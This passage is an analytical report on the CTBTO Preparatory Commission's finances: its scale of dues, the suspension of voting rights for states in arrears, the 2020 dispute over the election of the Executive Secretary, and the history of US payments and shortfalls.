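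Brazil's complaint has weakened over time, however. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France) had a combined UN rate of about 42% in 1997. In 2026 they owe 53% of the Commission's budget. Their share is large because they include the world's two largest economies, not because the scale was designed to charge them more. Some other verification bodies deliberately charge by activity instead of income.

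The scale also doesn't reflect who benefits. The Commission shares its data with tsunami warning centres in many member states, which is far more useful to a Pacific island than to a landlocked country. Yet Switzerland owes about $1.6 million for 2026, a thousand times as much as Tuvalu. These benefits would be hard to price, though, and the main one would be even harder to divide among states, because if the network deters a nuclear test, every country gains, including those that pay nothing.

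## What happens to states that do not pay?

Under the Preparatory Commission's founding resolution, a state that has not paid its dues loses its vote 365 days after it receives the bill. The resolution sets no other penalty, such as interest, expulsion or loss of access to monitoring data. At the end of 2025, members still owed about $24 million of that year's dues.

### One year's grace or two years' dues?

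Published accounts disagree about when a state loses its vote. The CTBTO's website gives the 365-day rule, but the *Hiroshima Report 2024*, a survey of nuclear disarmament by Hiroshima for Global Peace, says Iran had no vote at the end of 2023 because its arrears had reached two years' dues.

The 365-day rule applies to the Commission and is in paragraph 5(b) of the founding resolution. The two-year threshold applies to the future permanent organisation and is in Article II, paragraph 11 of the treaty, as published by the Federation of American Scientists.

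| | Commission (now) | Permanent organisation (after entry into force) |
|---|---|---|
| A state loses its vote when | any part of a bill is unpaid 365 days after receipt | its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the preceding two full years |
| It gets the vote back when | it has paid in full | its arrears fall below that threshold |
| Members can waive the rule if | the cause was beyond the state's control | the cause was beyond the state's control |

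Paragraph 5(b) of the resolution deals specifically with voting, and it would be pointless if the treaty's two-year threshold already applied. That counts against using paragraph 5(c) to apply the threshold now, although 5(c) does require the Commission's funding to follow the treaty's provisions, adjusted for the differences between the two bodies.

The Commission's practice also suggests that it applies the 365-day rule. *Stop Muddying The Waters On The Appointment Of The CTBTO Executive Secretary* (Rauf, 2021), an opinion piece by a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, describes a state that regained its vote in December 2020 by paying off a debt of a few hundred dollars. Two years' dues at the minimum rate were then about $2,600, so no state could have lost its vote over a debt that small under the two-year rule. The Hiroshima Report is probably right that Iran had no vote,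 but it gives the wrong rule.

The treaty's rule is much more lenient towards large debtors than the Commission's. At 2026 rates, the United States could owe almost $67 million, or 45% of a year's budget, and still vote in the permanent organisation. In the Commission, a single overdue dollar is enough for a state to lose its vote, although a state can pay its whole bill 11 months late without penalty.

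A waiver restores a state's vote, but the state still owes the money. To get one, the state has to apply and explain why it could not pay, and the other members then decide.

### The payment record

The usual measure is the collection rate, the percentage of a year's dues that the Commission has received by a given date. It fell sharply in 2025, according to the CTBTO:

| Dues received by 31 December of the same year | Dollar part | Euro part |
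|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| 2025 | 84.3% | 83.5% |

Members left about $12.8 million plus €9.5 million of the 2025 budget unpaid, or about $24 million in total at $1.17 to the euro. If they had paid at the 2024 rates, the shortfall would have been only about $8 million. In November 2024, the Executive Secretary told members, with some reservation, that prompt payment was still "going quite well" (CTBTO, 2024).

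The CTBTO updates its payment list at least once a week. The list names only the states that have paid in full or in part, so readers have to work out who has paid nothing. The last column below shows this for the 187 states that were signatories on all three dates, so it leaves out Tonga.

| Date of list | Paid that year's dues in full | Paid in part | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2024 | 88 | 15 | 84 |
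| 31 December 2025 | 104 | 20 | 63 |
| 23 August 2026 | 95 | 27 | 65 |

The lists give no amounts, so a state that has paid 99% of its bill looks the same as one that has paid 1%. They also cover only one year's dues. A state that spent 2025 paying off older debts could be on neither list for that year.

### Small debts, late payments and large defaults

The number of states in debt is a poor guide to how much money is missing. If all 26 UN members assessed at the minimum rate stopped paying, the Commission would lose roughly 0.03% of its income.

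Some of the states on neither list for 2025, including Chile, Colombia, Iran and Nigeria, owe much more than the minimum. But the total owed by small and medium-sized debtors is still small. In 2024 the shortfall from all members was only about 5%, and some of that was probably late payments from larger contributors. The Commission can plan for a gap of that size because many of the same states fall behind every year.

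Late payers can owe far larger sums, but they do pay. CTBTO figures for 23 June 2024 list France and Japan among the states that had paid in part, but do not list China or Russia as having paid in full or in part. The CTBTO's list of 29 September shows that France, Egypt and Indonesia had paid in full by then, but China and Japan had not. China's share of that year's budget was more than 15%, and the Commission had collected about 95% by the end of December, so China must have paid most of its dues by then.

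As of 23 August 2026, China and Russia had paid only part of their dues. This seems fairly ordinary, since both were also late in 2024 and both paid in full for 2025. But the Commission must still pay its staff and contractors while it waits, so it has to keep money in reserve or put off purchases.

The part payments may also be smaller than they look. All 104 states that had paid their 2025 dues in full were on one of the two lists for 2026 by 23 August, including Haiti and Niger. It would be surprising if all 104 governments had sent money by then, so some of the "payments" may be credits, perhaps from the cash surplus that the Commission owed its members. If so, China and Russia may have sent little new money by August.

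The Commission is hurt most when a large payer defaults. According to the CTBTO's list, the United States was the only one of the ten largest payers that had not paid its 2025 dues in full by the end of the year, so its unpaid dues probably account for most of the fall in the collection rate. In August 2026 the United States was on neither of the CTBTO's payment lists for that year, so the Commission could have collected at most 77% of the 2026 budget by then.

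### The 2020 dispute over who could vote

Members had an unusually strong reason to care about their votes in 2020, because they planned to choose the next head of the Secretariat that November. The second term of the Executive Secretary, Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso, was due to end in July 2021. As of July 2020, 73 of the 184 signatories had no vote because of unpaid dues, according to *CTBTO Begins Leadership Selection Process* (Kimball, 2020). The number was higher than usual, partly because of the pandemic.

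The G77 and China argued that the election would not be legitimate unless every signatory could take part. Other states, mainly European, replied that letting debtors vote would set a bad precedent. The June session ended without agreement, and members needed three more meetings in July to settle the procedure.

Under that procedure, states had to pay what they owed by 15 September to vote or nominate a candidate. The Commission could make exceptions for states that had not paid for reasons beyond their control, and would also consider exceptions for states that were making progress in paying their dues or had negotiated a payment plan.

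The deadline had little immediate effect. The number of states without a vote fell to 66 by 9 September, according to the European Union's *Statement on the occasion of the resumed 54th Session* (2020), and Kimball counted 65 four days later. They included Yemen, which was in a civil war; the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out nuclear tests; and Brazil, whose failure to pay is harder to explain by poverty.

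Twenty-nine states applied for waivers. The European Union accepted that some of them could not pay, but warned against giving others a reason not to pay. The main difficulty with any waiver is that if it is easy to get, states that struggled to pay will seem to have done so needlessly.

On 12 October the members voted on three proposals, which Kimball describes. Each needed a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions.

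| Proposal | Who would get their vote back | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Group | All 29 applicants | 35 | 42 | 12 | 45% |
| Russia | 15 states | 43 | 42 | 14 | 51% |
| Canada | Nine states | 52 | 20 | 16 | 72% |

Only the Canadian proposal passed. It covered nine states, but Botswana had paid before the vote and regained its rights automatically, so the waivers went to the other eight: Afghanistan, Comoros, Ecuador, Libya, Panama, Peru, Sudan and Yemen. PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* dates the decision to 19 October and gives 25 applicants instead of 29, but the same sizes for the Canadian and Russian lists.

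The choice between those two lists was about more than money. The United States strongly opposed the Russian list, apparently because it included Iran. Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, told PassBlue that the decision was "politically motivated" and that the Russian list had followed the criteria agreed in July. He had a point, since those criteria mentioned payment plans and Iran had one. France and Germany also voted for the Russian list, so the dispute was not simply between Russia and the West.

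### A few hundred dollars and one vote

A lockdown in Vienna then forced members to postpone the election scheduled for 25–27 November, as Arms Control Today's *Pandemic Delays CTBTO Leadership Vote* (2020) reports. This gave states in arrears a few more weeks to pay, and some did. The number of states with a vote rose from 123 after the October decision to 141 by 18 December.

A small debt may have changed the result of the last ballot that day. *States Fail to Agree on CTBTO Leader* (Kimball, 2021) reports that Robert Floyd of Australia received 91 votes, with 46 against and three abstentions. He needed 92 of the 137 votes counted, so he fell one short. Rauf adds that the target had been 91 until a state paid the few hundred dollars it owed, just before the last two rounds. If that state voted against Floyd, its payment kept him from winning that day.

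Diplomats told Kimball that lingering resentment over the October dispute had affected the vote. The contest went into 2021, when more payments would become overdue and some states that could vote in December might lose that right. In March the Commission in effect relaxed the 365-day rule for this election by letting every state that had taken part in the December voting vote again, along with new signatories and any state that cleared its arrears. Members eventually appointed Floyd. Kimball's *States Finally Settle on Next Leader for CTBTO* calls the selection "an unusually contentious process".

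### What became of the waivers and payment plans

A payment plan does not restore a state's vote by itself. According to Kimball, Afghanistan, Gambia, Iran, Libya and Sudan had negotiated plans by October 2020. Afghanistan, Libya and Sudan got their votes back under the Canadian proposal, but Gambia and Iran did not.

The later payment lists suggest that these plans had mixed results at best. Gambia paid its 2024 dues in full by June of that year, paid in full for 2025, and had paid part of its 2026 dues by August. The other four did not appear on the lists for the end of 2025 or August 2026. They may still have been paying off older bills, which the lists would not show. The terms of the plans might show whether they were, but the Commission's public lists do not include them.

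States that received waivers have not become regular payers either. Of the eight, only Peru had paid its 2026 dues in full by August. Ecuador and Panama had paid part of their 2025 dues but nothing for 2026. Afghanistan, Comoros, Libya, Sudan and Yemen were not listed as having paid any of their dues for either year. This suggests that causes "beyond the control" of a state can last much longer than one election. It doesn't show that the waivers encouraged states not to pay, because most of these countries have been through war or severe economic trouble.

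### How many states have no vote now?

Probably no more than about 65 states are without a vote. The published lists don't identify them, but they allow an estimate. At the end of 2025, 83 signatories had not paid that year's dues in full, and by August 2026 those debts were more than a year old. Eighteen of the 83 had since paid some or all of their 2026 dues, presumably after clearing the older debt, which leaves 65.

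The true number of states without a vote could be lower, because some may have paid their 2025 dues in full but nothing yet towards 2026, and others may have waivers. It could be slightly higher if a state can pay towards a new bill before it has settled the old one. The United States is among the 65 and would have no vote unless it has cleared its 2025 balance. The estimate is about a third of the membership, close to the 65 or 66 states that had no vote in September 2020.

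### Does losing the vote make states pay?

The best evidence that the sanction works comes from the months before the 2020 ballot:

| Date | States without a vote |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 73 |
| 9 September 2020 | 66 |
| Mid-October 2020, after the waivers | 61 |
| 18 December 2020 | 43 |

The number of states without a vote fell by 30 between July and December. Eight of those states had received waivers, so about 22 had paid what they owed. Rauf writes that members paid dues and arrears "in record numbers" because of the effort to get as many states as possible to vote, and that the organisation's finances had never been better.

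The timing of these payments is hard to explain without the election, especially for the state that paid a few hundred dollars between rounds of voting, though some of the states might have paid by December anyway. Governments seem to pay what they owe to regain their vote when there is a decision they want to vote on.

The Commission rarely votes. According to PassBlue, the October 2020 decision was the first controversial one in its 24-year history to go to a two-thirds majority vote. A state in arrears remains a member and keeps its representative, so in an ordinary year, when decisions are made by consensus, it may hardly notice the loss of its vote. Contested elections for Executive Secretary are too infrequent to make the penalty much stronger. Floyd took over in 2021, and if he serves two four-year terms, the next election will be for a term starting in 2029.

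The right to vote still has some value when decisions are made by consensus, because members know who could vote if talks failed, and a state that cannot vote is easier to ignore. But the threat of losing it is a weak incentive for a finance ministry with more urgent bills, and it has not stopped about a third of the members from falling more than a year behind on their payments.

The threat of losing a vote should also work best on the states whose money matters least, because Tuvalu and the United States have one vote each despite the enormous difference in their dues. Large payers have better reasons to pay, such as access to the data and influence over the organisation, and they can keep much of that influence without a vote. The United States lost its vote in May 2007, when it owed $38 million, according to The Washington Times (2007).

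In practice, poor states lose the most. The applicants in 2020 were mainly developing countries in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia, along with some small island states. Their votes were almost the only formal power they had in the Commission, and many lost them over sums too small to affect the budget, because the rule applies to a debt of any size.

A suspended state can return to regular payment, as Brazil did. It had no vote in September 2020, but it paid in full for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and had done so for 2026 by August. It is unclear whether losing its vote influenced this. Brazil can afford its dues, and its payments may have followed changes in its national budget.

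## Why does the United States pay for a treaty it has not ratified?

The United States owes dues to the Commission because it signed the treaty in 1996. It has usually paid them because successive administrations, including some that opposed the treaty, wanted the monitoring data. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted against ratification by 51 to 48, with one senator voting "present". *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Nikitin 2016), a report by Congress's research service, says the treaty then went to the calendar of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where it remained in 2016. Taheran, writing for the Arms Control Association, adds that the Senate did not send it back to the executive branch. The United States therefore remains a signatory and a member of the Commission.

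### How the money reaches Vienna

The State Department asks Congress for the money every year, as part of an account called Nonproliferation, Anti-Terrorism, Demining and Related Programs. The account came to $921 million in fiscal year 2023, most of it for counter-terrorism assistance and clearing mines and other weapons. For that year, the U.S. Department of State's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2024) lists $30.0 million for the Commission's International Monitoring System (IMS) and $3.0 million for special contributions to the Commission, together 3.6% of the account.

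The larger item covers the dues and some extra projects to improve the network. A task force from the Departments of State, Energy and Defense and the intelligence agencies recommends these projects after consulting the Secretariat. The same item pays for a tax agreement that helps the Secretariat hire Americans, who owe US income tax on salaries that most of their colleagues receive tax-free. The special contributions are voluntary and fund improvements that the United States chooses.

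After Congress approves the money, the White House budget office releases it to the State Department, which pays the Commission. The US fiscal year begins on 1 October, three months before the Commission's, so the money could arrive early, but it often arrives late.

By Nikitin's figures, the Commission's 2016 budget was $37.2 million plus €80.7 million, and the American share was 22.39%, which agrees with the formula for adjusting the UN scale. At her exchange rate of $1.11 to the euro, the United States owed about $28.4 million. (Her own figure of $26.4 million adds the dollar and euro amounts without converting the euros.) On 26 August it still owed $20.1 million, almost exactly the euro part of its bill, so it had probably paid the dollar part but not yet the euro part.

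Nikitin attributes the delay to the United States paying once its budget has become law. But Congress had passed the 2016 budget the previous December. Either something else delayed the payment, or the State Department meant to pay part of the 2016 dues out of the next year's money.

### Requested, provided and paid

Where a table cell has two sums, the second is for special contributions. A dash means the table's sources give no figure. The last column refers to the Commission's dues for the calendar year, which does not match the US fiscal year exactly.

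| US fiscal year | Requested (millions) | Provided (millions) | Dues the US had paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $9.9 | $25.0 | All, by the end of 2010 |
| 2011 | $33.0 + $10.0 | $33.0 + $7.5 | All, by August 2016 |
| 2013 | $33.0 + $3.5 | $31.3 + $7.1 | All, by August 2016 |
| 2015 | $30.3 + $1.7 | $30.3 + $1.7 | All, by August 2016 |
| 2016 | $33.0 in total | $31.0 + $2.0 | About $8.3 million, by 26 August 2016 |
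| 2017 | $29.0 + $3.0 | $32.0 in total | – |
| 2023 | – | $30.0 + $3.0 | – |
| 2024 | – | $30.0 + $1.0 | At least 70%, by the end of 2024 |

The figures up to 2016 come from Nikitin, and those for 2023 come from the State Department. The 2024 payment is an estimate based on that year's collection rates, which were too high for the United States to have left more than about 30% of either the dollar or the euro part unpaid.

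Congress has sometimes provided more than the president requested. For 2009 the Bush administration asked for $9.9 million, and Congress provided two and a half times as much. Since 2014 the amounts requested and provided have been close.

The State Department seems to have been slow to spend the 2024 money. According to OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a copy of the budget office's release orders, the $30.0 million was part of a balance the department carried into the next fiscal year on 1 October 2024. If the money was for the 2024 dues, the United States paid them in the last three months of the Commission's year.

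The main item in US funding for the Commission has stayed close to $30 million a year since 2010, although part of the US dues is charged in euros. After the dues were paid in 2016, a couple of million dollars remained for projects and the tax agreement. At $1.17 to the euro, the US dues for 2026 come to about $33.7 million, so $30 million would not cover them.

### A debt or a gift?

The Commission regards the payment as a debt, because its founding resolution says that all signatories "shall" meet its costs. The American position is less clear. According to Nikitin, the Obama administration called even the main $33 million a "voluntary contribution" in its budget requests for 2011 and 2013. But the State Department's request of March 2024 says that the main item "covers the U.S. assessed contribution". The Commission billed the United States the same way throughout.

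The account used to pay the Commission suggests that Washington treats these dues differently from its others. The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request* explains that the State Department pays its assessed dues to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from an account for international organisations. It pays the Commission from a security assistance account, which also funds a voluntary contribution to the Atomic Energy Agency on top of its dues.

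This arrangement may have protected the Commission in 2017. The first Trump administration proposed cutting the account for international organisations by 31%, from $1,446 million to $996 million, and considered not paying some dues in full. But the administration requested $31.0 million for the Commission, only 6% less than the $33 million it received in fiscal 2016. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty, called this "remarkable".

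Congress has to approve the money every year, so within the US government the payment works much like an annual grant, even when officials call it an assessed contribution. But if Congress provides too little, the Commission records the shortfall as arrears and can suspend the American vote. The United States acted as if it accepted that it owed such arrears when it paid off $22.3 million in old dues in 2010.

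### What Congress allows the money to pay for

The main restriction is section 1279E of the defence policy act for fiscal 2018, which bars American funds for the Commission except those related to the IMS. The Bush administration had already made a similar commitment in its 2007 budget request, which promised that none of the money would support "activities that are not related to the IMS", on the grounds that the administration did not want the treaty to enter into force. The Obama administration dropped this position in 2009, when Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the United States was prepared to pay its share of the Commission's budget.

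Two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Joe Wilson, then tried to write the restriction into law. They introduced two bills after the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2310 in support of the treaty in September 2016, and two more in February 2017. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the House turned Wilson's bill into an amendment to the defence bill and adopted it by voice vote. The Senate's version had no such clause, but negotiators from the two chambers kept it in the final text, as the Arms Control Association's *Final NDAA Restricts CTBTO Funding* reports. It became law in December 2017.

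The section also declares that Resolution 2310 does not oblige the United States to avoid acts that conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. This declaration does not affect the dues, and the Arms Control Association saw no practical legal effect in it, because any such duty comes from the American signature, not the resolution.

The restriction was still in force in June 2026, when Representative Bill Foster (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed repealing it.

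How much it restricts depends on what counts as "related to" the monitoring system. On a strict reading, the United States might withhold the fifth of its dues that does not pay for verification, about $6 million of $30 million. It would then never pay in full, and would lose its vote after a year.

The State Department does not seem to read the law that way. Its 2024 request, written more than six years after the law passed, covers the whole assessed contribution under a heading that mentions only the monitoring system. This label causes the Commission little difficulty because verification costs far more than the United States pays. The Secretariat can count the American money towards the stations and use other members' dues for its offices and meetings. The Arms Control Association likewise thought the law might not change the total available for the network, although it disliked the political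 signal.

The stations are also hard to separate in practice from the rest of the Commission's work. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, pointed out in its *U.S. Support for the CTBTO Enhances U.S. and Global Security* (2017) that many of the Commission's staff support the network directly or indirectly. The readings that stations send to Vienna are of little use unless staff there process them.

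### American stations and help in kind

The United States hosts more of the network's facilities than any other country, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016), and it pays their running costs itself. It has also helped develop software for the International Data Centre. The Arms Control Association valued this help in kind at more than $5 million in 2015 and $9 million in 2016. The 2016 figure equals about a third of that year's dues.

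The Defense Department is responsible for the American stations. Its Nuclear Arms Control Technologies programme aims to make them more reliable and easier to maintain, according to HigherGov's *Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction Systems Development*, a summary of the department's budget papers. For fiscal 2026, the programme planned to bring the 32nd American station into operation and begin testing a new generation of equipment for collecting radioactive particles and gases.

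The budget line that includes this programme is a poor guide to what the stations cost. It is a development budget, so it probably leaves out much of the cost of running them. The line was between $4.5 million and $7.2 million a year from 2015 to 2018, and the Department of Defense wrote in its request for 2018 that it specifically supported technology for the IMS. By 2024 the line had reached $14.0 million, but it also paid for other work, such as modelling the effects of nuclear weapons.

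The State Department's special contributions came to $28.2 million for fiscal years 2011 to 2016. One aim in 2014 was to persuade producers of medical isotopes to release less xenon, a radioactive gas the network looks for, because their emissions make the stations' readings harder to interpret.

### What the United States gets for its money

Supporters argue that the network gives the United States data it could not easily collect alone. The US Air Force already watches for nuclear explosions with its own sensors, part of what officials call "national technical means". But the Commission receives data from stations in 89 countries, including Russia and China, which are unlikely to let the Air Force install equipment on their territory. The United States also gets the whole network's data while owing less than a quarter of the cost, about $1 for every $3.40 the other members owe.

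The most persuasive endorsement of the network comes from the first Trump administration, which announced in February 2018 that it would not seek ratification. In its budget request for 2018, the administration called the network's data an "important supplement" to national monitoring and warned that a weaker network "could deprive the U.S. of an irreplaceable source of nuclear explosion monitoring data". Departments write these requests to win money from Congress, so some exaggeration is likely, but this administration had no obvious reason to flatter the Commission.

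Another argument for paying is that other governments can check the Commission's data for themselves. If the United States used its own intelligence to accuse a country of testing, it would have to reveal secret sources or ask others to take its word. Kimball calls the Commission a neutral source that can "mobilize international action". In April 2017 the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, praised the Commission's "substantive and reliable data" on North Korea's tests.

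It is hard to tell how much the network adds to what the Air Force would detect anyway, because the performance of the national system is largely secret. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* cites a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study, which found that national monitoring and a completed IMS together could probably detect explosions of several kilotons even if a state tried to hide them. That finding doesn't show what either could do alone. The Arms Control Association also acknowledges that national networks are more sensitive in some regions.

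North Korea's tests, the network's best-known successes, don't settle the question either. The 2013 explosion, for example, was strong enough for ordinary earthquake monitoring to detect, so the United States would have known about it without the Commission. The network probably adds more when explosions are smaller, when they happen far from American sensors, or when other governments need convincing.

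The Commission's monitoring network may add little at the smallest yields. The main American accusations against Russia and China concern very small tests, and the Commission's data have not publicly confirmed them. Kimball says the network can detect any "militarily significant" explosion, but people who worry about small tests would disagree about which ones are significant.

The phrase "buying data" is also slightly misleading, because members in arrears keep their access to the data and the United States could too. But its share of the budget is so large that the network it relies on would probably deteriorate if it stopped paying for long. Kimball adds that other states might respond by cutting their own payments or withholding data from stations on their territory.

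### The case against paying

A writer at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, objects to giving $29 million a year to an "interim" body that is nearly three decades old. The writer argues that the United States is funding the treaty's organisation even though it has not ratified the treaty and has no obligations under it. The writer adds that the hundreds of millions of dollars spent have not slowed the growth of the Chinese and North Korean arsenals or the modernisation of Russia's.

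The writer's total is right, since Nikitin's figures for fiscal 2002 to 2016 add up to about $397 million, including special contributions. The writer also describes the Commission fairly, since it has no end date and its members may go on paying for decades. But the United States is partly responsible for the wait, because it is one of the states that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. The dues follow from signing the treaty, so failing to ratify it does not cancel them.

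The growth of other countries' arsenals is a weaker argument against paying. It may be a good reason to doubt that a test ban limits warhead numbers, but the United States could reject the treaty and still want to know when another country tests a weapon. The Bush and first Trump administrations took roughly this position.

The complaint about "double billing" is stronger. The United States pays for its own stations and, through its dues, helps pay for stations elsewhere. The Hudson writer suggests that it should cover only about 22% of the upkeep of its own stations and that the Commission should pay the rest. This would have saved the United States at most about $7 million in 2016, because not all of its $9 million of in-kind help that year was for stations. Other members would have had to make up the difference, or the Commission would have had less to spend on its other stations.

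Other host countries also pay for most of the upkeep of their auxiliary seismic stations, so the writer overstates how unusual the United States is by saying it may be the only country to pay for its own stations.

The most serious objection is that governments may be able to interrupt the monitoring data when they have something to hide. A Russian monitoring station shut down in 2019 after a failed test of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the State Department reported in 2020 that China often blocked data from its stations. The network may therefore be least dependable in some of the places that matter most to Washington. Stations in neighbouring countries can still detect a large explosion, but they are a poor substitute for a nearby station when the explosion is small or the evidence is radioactive gas.

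Even so, the Hudson article does not propose ending the payments. It calls for clear goals and ways to measure results, supports limiting the money to the monitoring system, and says the Commission should hold members responsible for keeping their stations running. It also calls the $29 million a "relatively small investment" compared with a new B-21 bomber, which it prices at $700 million, or about 24 years of payments to the Commission.

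## What happened when the United States fell behind?

The United States has twice left a large part of its dues unpaid. By May 2007 it owed the Commission $38 million and had no vote, and it took until 2010 to catch up. At the end of 2025 it was behind again, probably by $18 million to $24 million, and by 23 August 2026 the Commission had listed no US payment for that year. Congress and then a new president ended the first shortfall, but extra money from Congress may not be enough to end the second.

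### How the first debt built up

The shortfall began in 2002, when the Bush administration stopped paying the American share of the cost of preparing for on-site inspections, only about $800,000 a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Must Remedy Past U.S. Funding Shortfalls* (2007), the administration argued that it should not have to pay for inspections that could take place only once the treaty was in force. The Washington Times reports that the administration also doubted the inspections would be effective.

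The argument makes some sense for a government that does not want the treaty to enter into force. But the Commission charges each state a share of the whole budget, so a state that withholds its inspection money pays about 96% of its bill and falls into arrears.

Budget cuts then did far more damage than the inspection policy. The administration and Congress provided $14.4 million a year for fiscal years 2006 and 2007, when dues were about $22 million the first year and $23.4 million the second. Officials told The Washington Times that the State Department had asked for so little in 2006 because of cuts across its budget. It meant to ask for more the next year but missed the White House budget office's deadline for revised figures. Few people in Congress knew about the problem.

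The Arms Control Association put the total debt in May 2007 at $38.3 million. That figure seems to include the entire bill for 2007, which was only a few months old. Without it, the older debt was about $14.9 million:

- about $4 million in withheld inspection money
- about $7 million from the 2006 cut
- about $4 million that could come from exchange rates or other late payments

Accounts differ on when the United States lost its vote. Officials in Vienna told The Washington Times that it happened in mid-May 2007. *Nuclear Weapons*, a Congressional Research Service report (Medalia, 2007), gives the date as 1 January. The January date is more likely, because the later suspensions also began on the first day of the year.

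Even people close to the Commission seem to have been confused about the rule. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Funding for CTBTO Lags*, from early 2007, quotes a senior diplomat in Vienna who thought the United States might lose its vote "sometime in 2008-2009", though by Medalia's dating it had already lost it. The article cites the treaty's two-year threshold, which does not apply to the Commission.

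### What the Commission said it could not finish

The Commission warned in May 2007 that it could not complete the monitoring network unless the United States paid. About 240 stations existed and another 80 were still to be built, some in remote or politically sensitive places such as Turkmenistan, which borders Iran. The diplomat quoted by the Arms Control Association expected the unbuilt stations to suffer most, followed by maintenance and replacement work at existing ones.

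The people who made these predictions wanted the money, and the worst predictions did not come true. The network kept growing after the United States paid, and it now has 301 stations. The shortfall probably delayed some stations, but it is hard to tell which, because the Commission also had to negotiate with host governments and build in difficult places.

Officials in Vienna also feared that other countries would copy the United States and withhold their dues. A few smaller states were already behind in early 2007, but they owed little by comparison. There is little sign that any large payer followed the American example.

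The Bush administration was divided. The Washington Times reported that most of the political appointees dealing with the issue were untroubled by losing the vote. They pointed out that the United States would keep receiving the monitoring data whether it paid or not. Intelligence officials and some civil servants wanted to pay the bill so that the Commission could build stations in places such as China.

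One official gave the newspaper a more practical reason to pay, saying that no Americans could work at the Commission until the United States settled its arrears. The founding resolution contains no such penalty, so the official may have been describing a hiring practice or may have been wrong.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, could be used to argue for or against paying. An experimental station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up traces of xenon gas from the test, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. But American sensors had found radioactive debris by 11 October, 11 days before Yellowknife's first xenon reading, and officials who thought the United States could manage with its own equipment could point to that.

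### How the United States paid off the first debt

The United States made three large payments over the next two years, and lost its vote twice more along the way:

| Date | Payment | American vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2007 | – | Suspended |
| 4 June 2007 | $10.0 million | Still suspended |
| 1 January 2008 | – | Suspended again |
| 25 February 2008 | $23.8 million | Restored |
| 1 January 2009 | – | Suspended again |
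| February 2009 | $20.5 million | Presumably restored |

The June 2007 payment came two weeks after the Arms Control Association publicised the debt. It was $4.4 million less than Congress had provided for that year, and Medalia notes that it did not fully cover the arrears from 2006. The United States must have regained its vote later in 2007, since Medalia records a new suspension in January 2008.

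For fiscal 2008, Congress provided more than the administration requested. The administration asked for $18.0 million, again less than a year's dues. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association urged Congress to approve that sum and add $10 million. The House voted for only $10.0 million, but in July 2007 the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended the full $28.0 million Kimball wanted. The two chambers settled on $23.8 million, which the State Department sent to the Commission in Vienna in February 2008.

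That restored the vote but covered only about one year's dues, so the United States stayed roughly a year behind. It lost its vote again the following January, when the 2008 bill became a year old. According to the Arms Control Association's *Obama Shifts U.S. Stance on CTBTO Funding*, this had happened several years in a row, and each suspension lasted a few months.

The February 2009 payment cleared all the arrears. Barack Obama, who supported the treaty, had become president a month earlier. Medalia reported in January 2009 that Congress had provided only about $10.2 million for the period up to 6 March, though the State Department could move money within the account. The payment was twice that, so the department probably moved money to cover it. The Obama administration then asked for $26 million for fiscal 2010, the first request since the Clinton years to match or exceed a year's dues.

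The United States still owed $24 million for 2009, and diplomats in Vienna said the $26 million would cover only that bill, leaving nothing for 2010. The United States caught up in 2010, when it paid off $22.3 million in old dues.

Losing its vote seems to have had little direct effect on the Bush administration, whose first request after the suspension became public was for $9.9 million, less than half a year's dues. The suspension may have helped indirectly by giving newspapers and campaigners a simple story, and Congress twice provided more than the administration requested. But the United States paid in full only after voters elected a president who supported the treaty.

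### How much of the 2025 bill is missing?

The second episode is harder to measure because the Commission's payment lists give no amounts. The CTBTO lists the United States among 20 states that had paid part of their 2025 dues by 31 December that year, and the collection rates narrow the range of possible US payments.

Members left 15.7% of the dollar dues and 16.5% of the euro dues for 2025 unpaid, a total shortfall of about $24 million at $1.17 to the euro. The American share of the dues was about 22.5%, or about $33.6 million. Even if every other member paid in full, the United States must have paid nearly $10 million.

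The US share of the shortfall also has a lower limit, about $18 million. Another 82 states had not paid in full, and Mexico has the largest bill among them. On the UN scale, their bills total less than 4% of the budget, or about $6 million. The lower limit assumes that none of the 82 had paid anything.

| 2025 dues, at €1 = $1.17 | If all other states had paid in full | If the other 82 debtors had paid nothing |
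|---|---|---|
| American dues unpaid | About $24 million | About $18 million |
| American dues paid | About $10 million | About $16 million |
| Share of the American bill unpaid | About 71% | About 54% |

The United States ended 2025 owing more than half of that year's dues. It usually pays late, but 2025 was worse than usual. By the end of 2024, it had paid at least 70% of its dues for that year.

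The United States may have sent money between January and 23 August 2026 even though it is not on the CTBTO list of that date. In June 2007 the Commission applied the American payment to the 2006 debt first, although Congress had provided the money for fiscal 2007. If the Commission still does this, it would have applied any American money that arrived in early 2026 to the 2025 balance, and the 2026 list would not show it.

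The United States therefore owed at least all of its 2026 dues in August, about $33.7 million. If it had also paid nothing towards the 2025 balance, it owed as much as $58 million.

### Requests, appropriations and a slow review

The money is most likely missing because of a review of international organisations that President Donald Trump ordered on 4 February 2025. The State Department had 180 days to decide which bodies the United States should stay in and fund. It missed that deadline, and the White House did not announce the results until January 2026.

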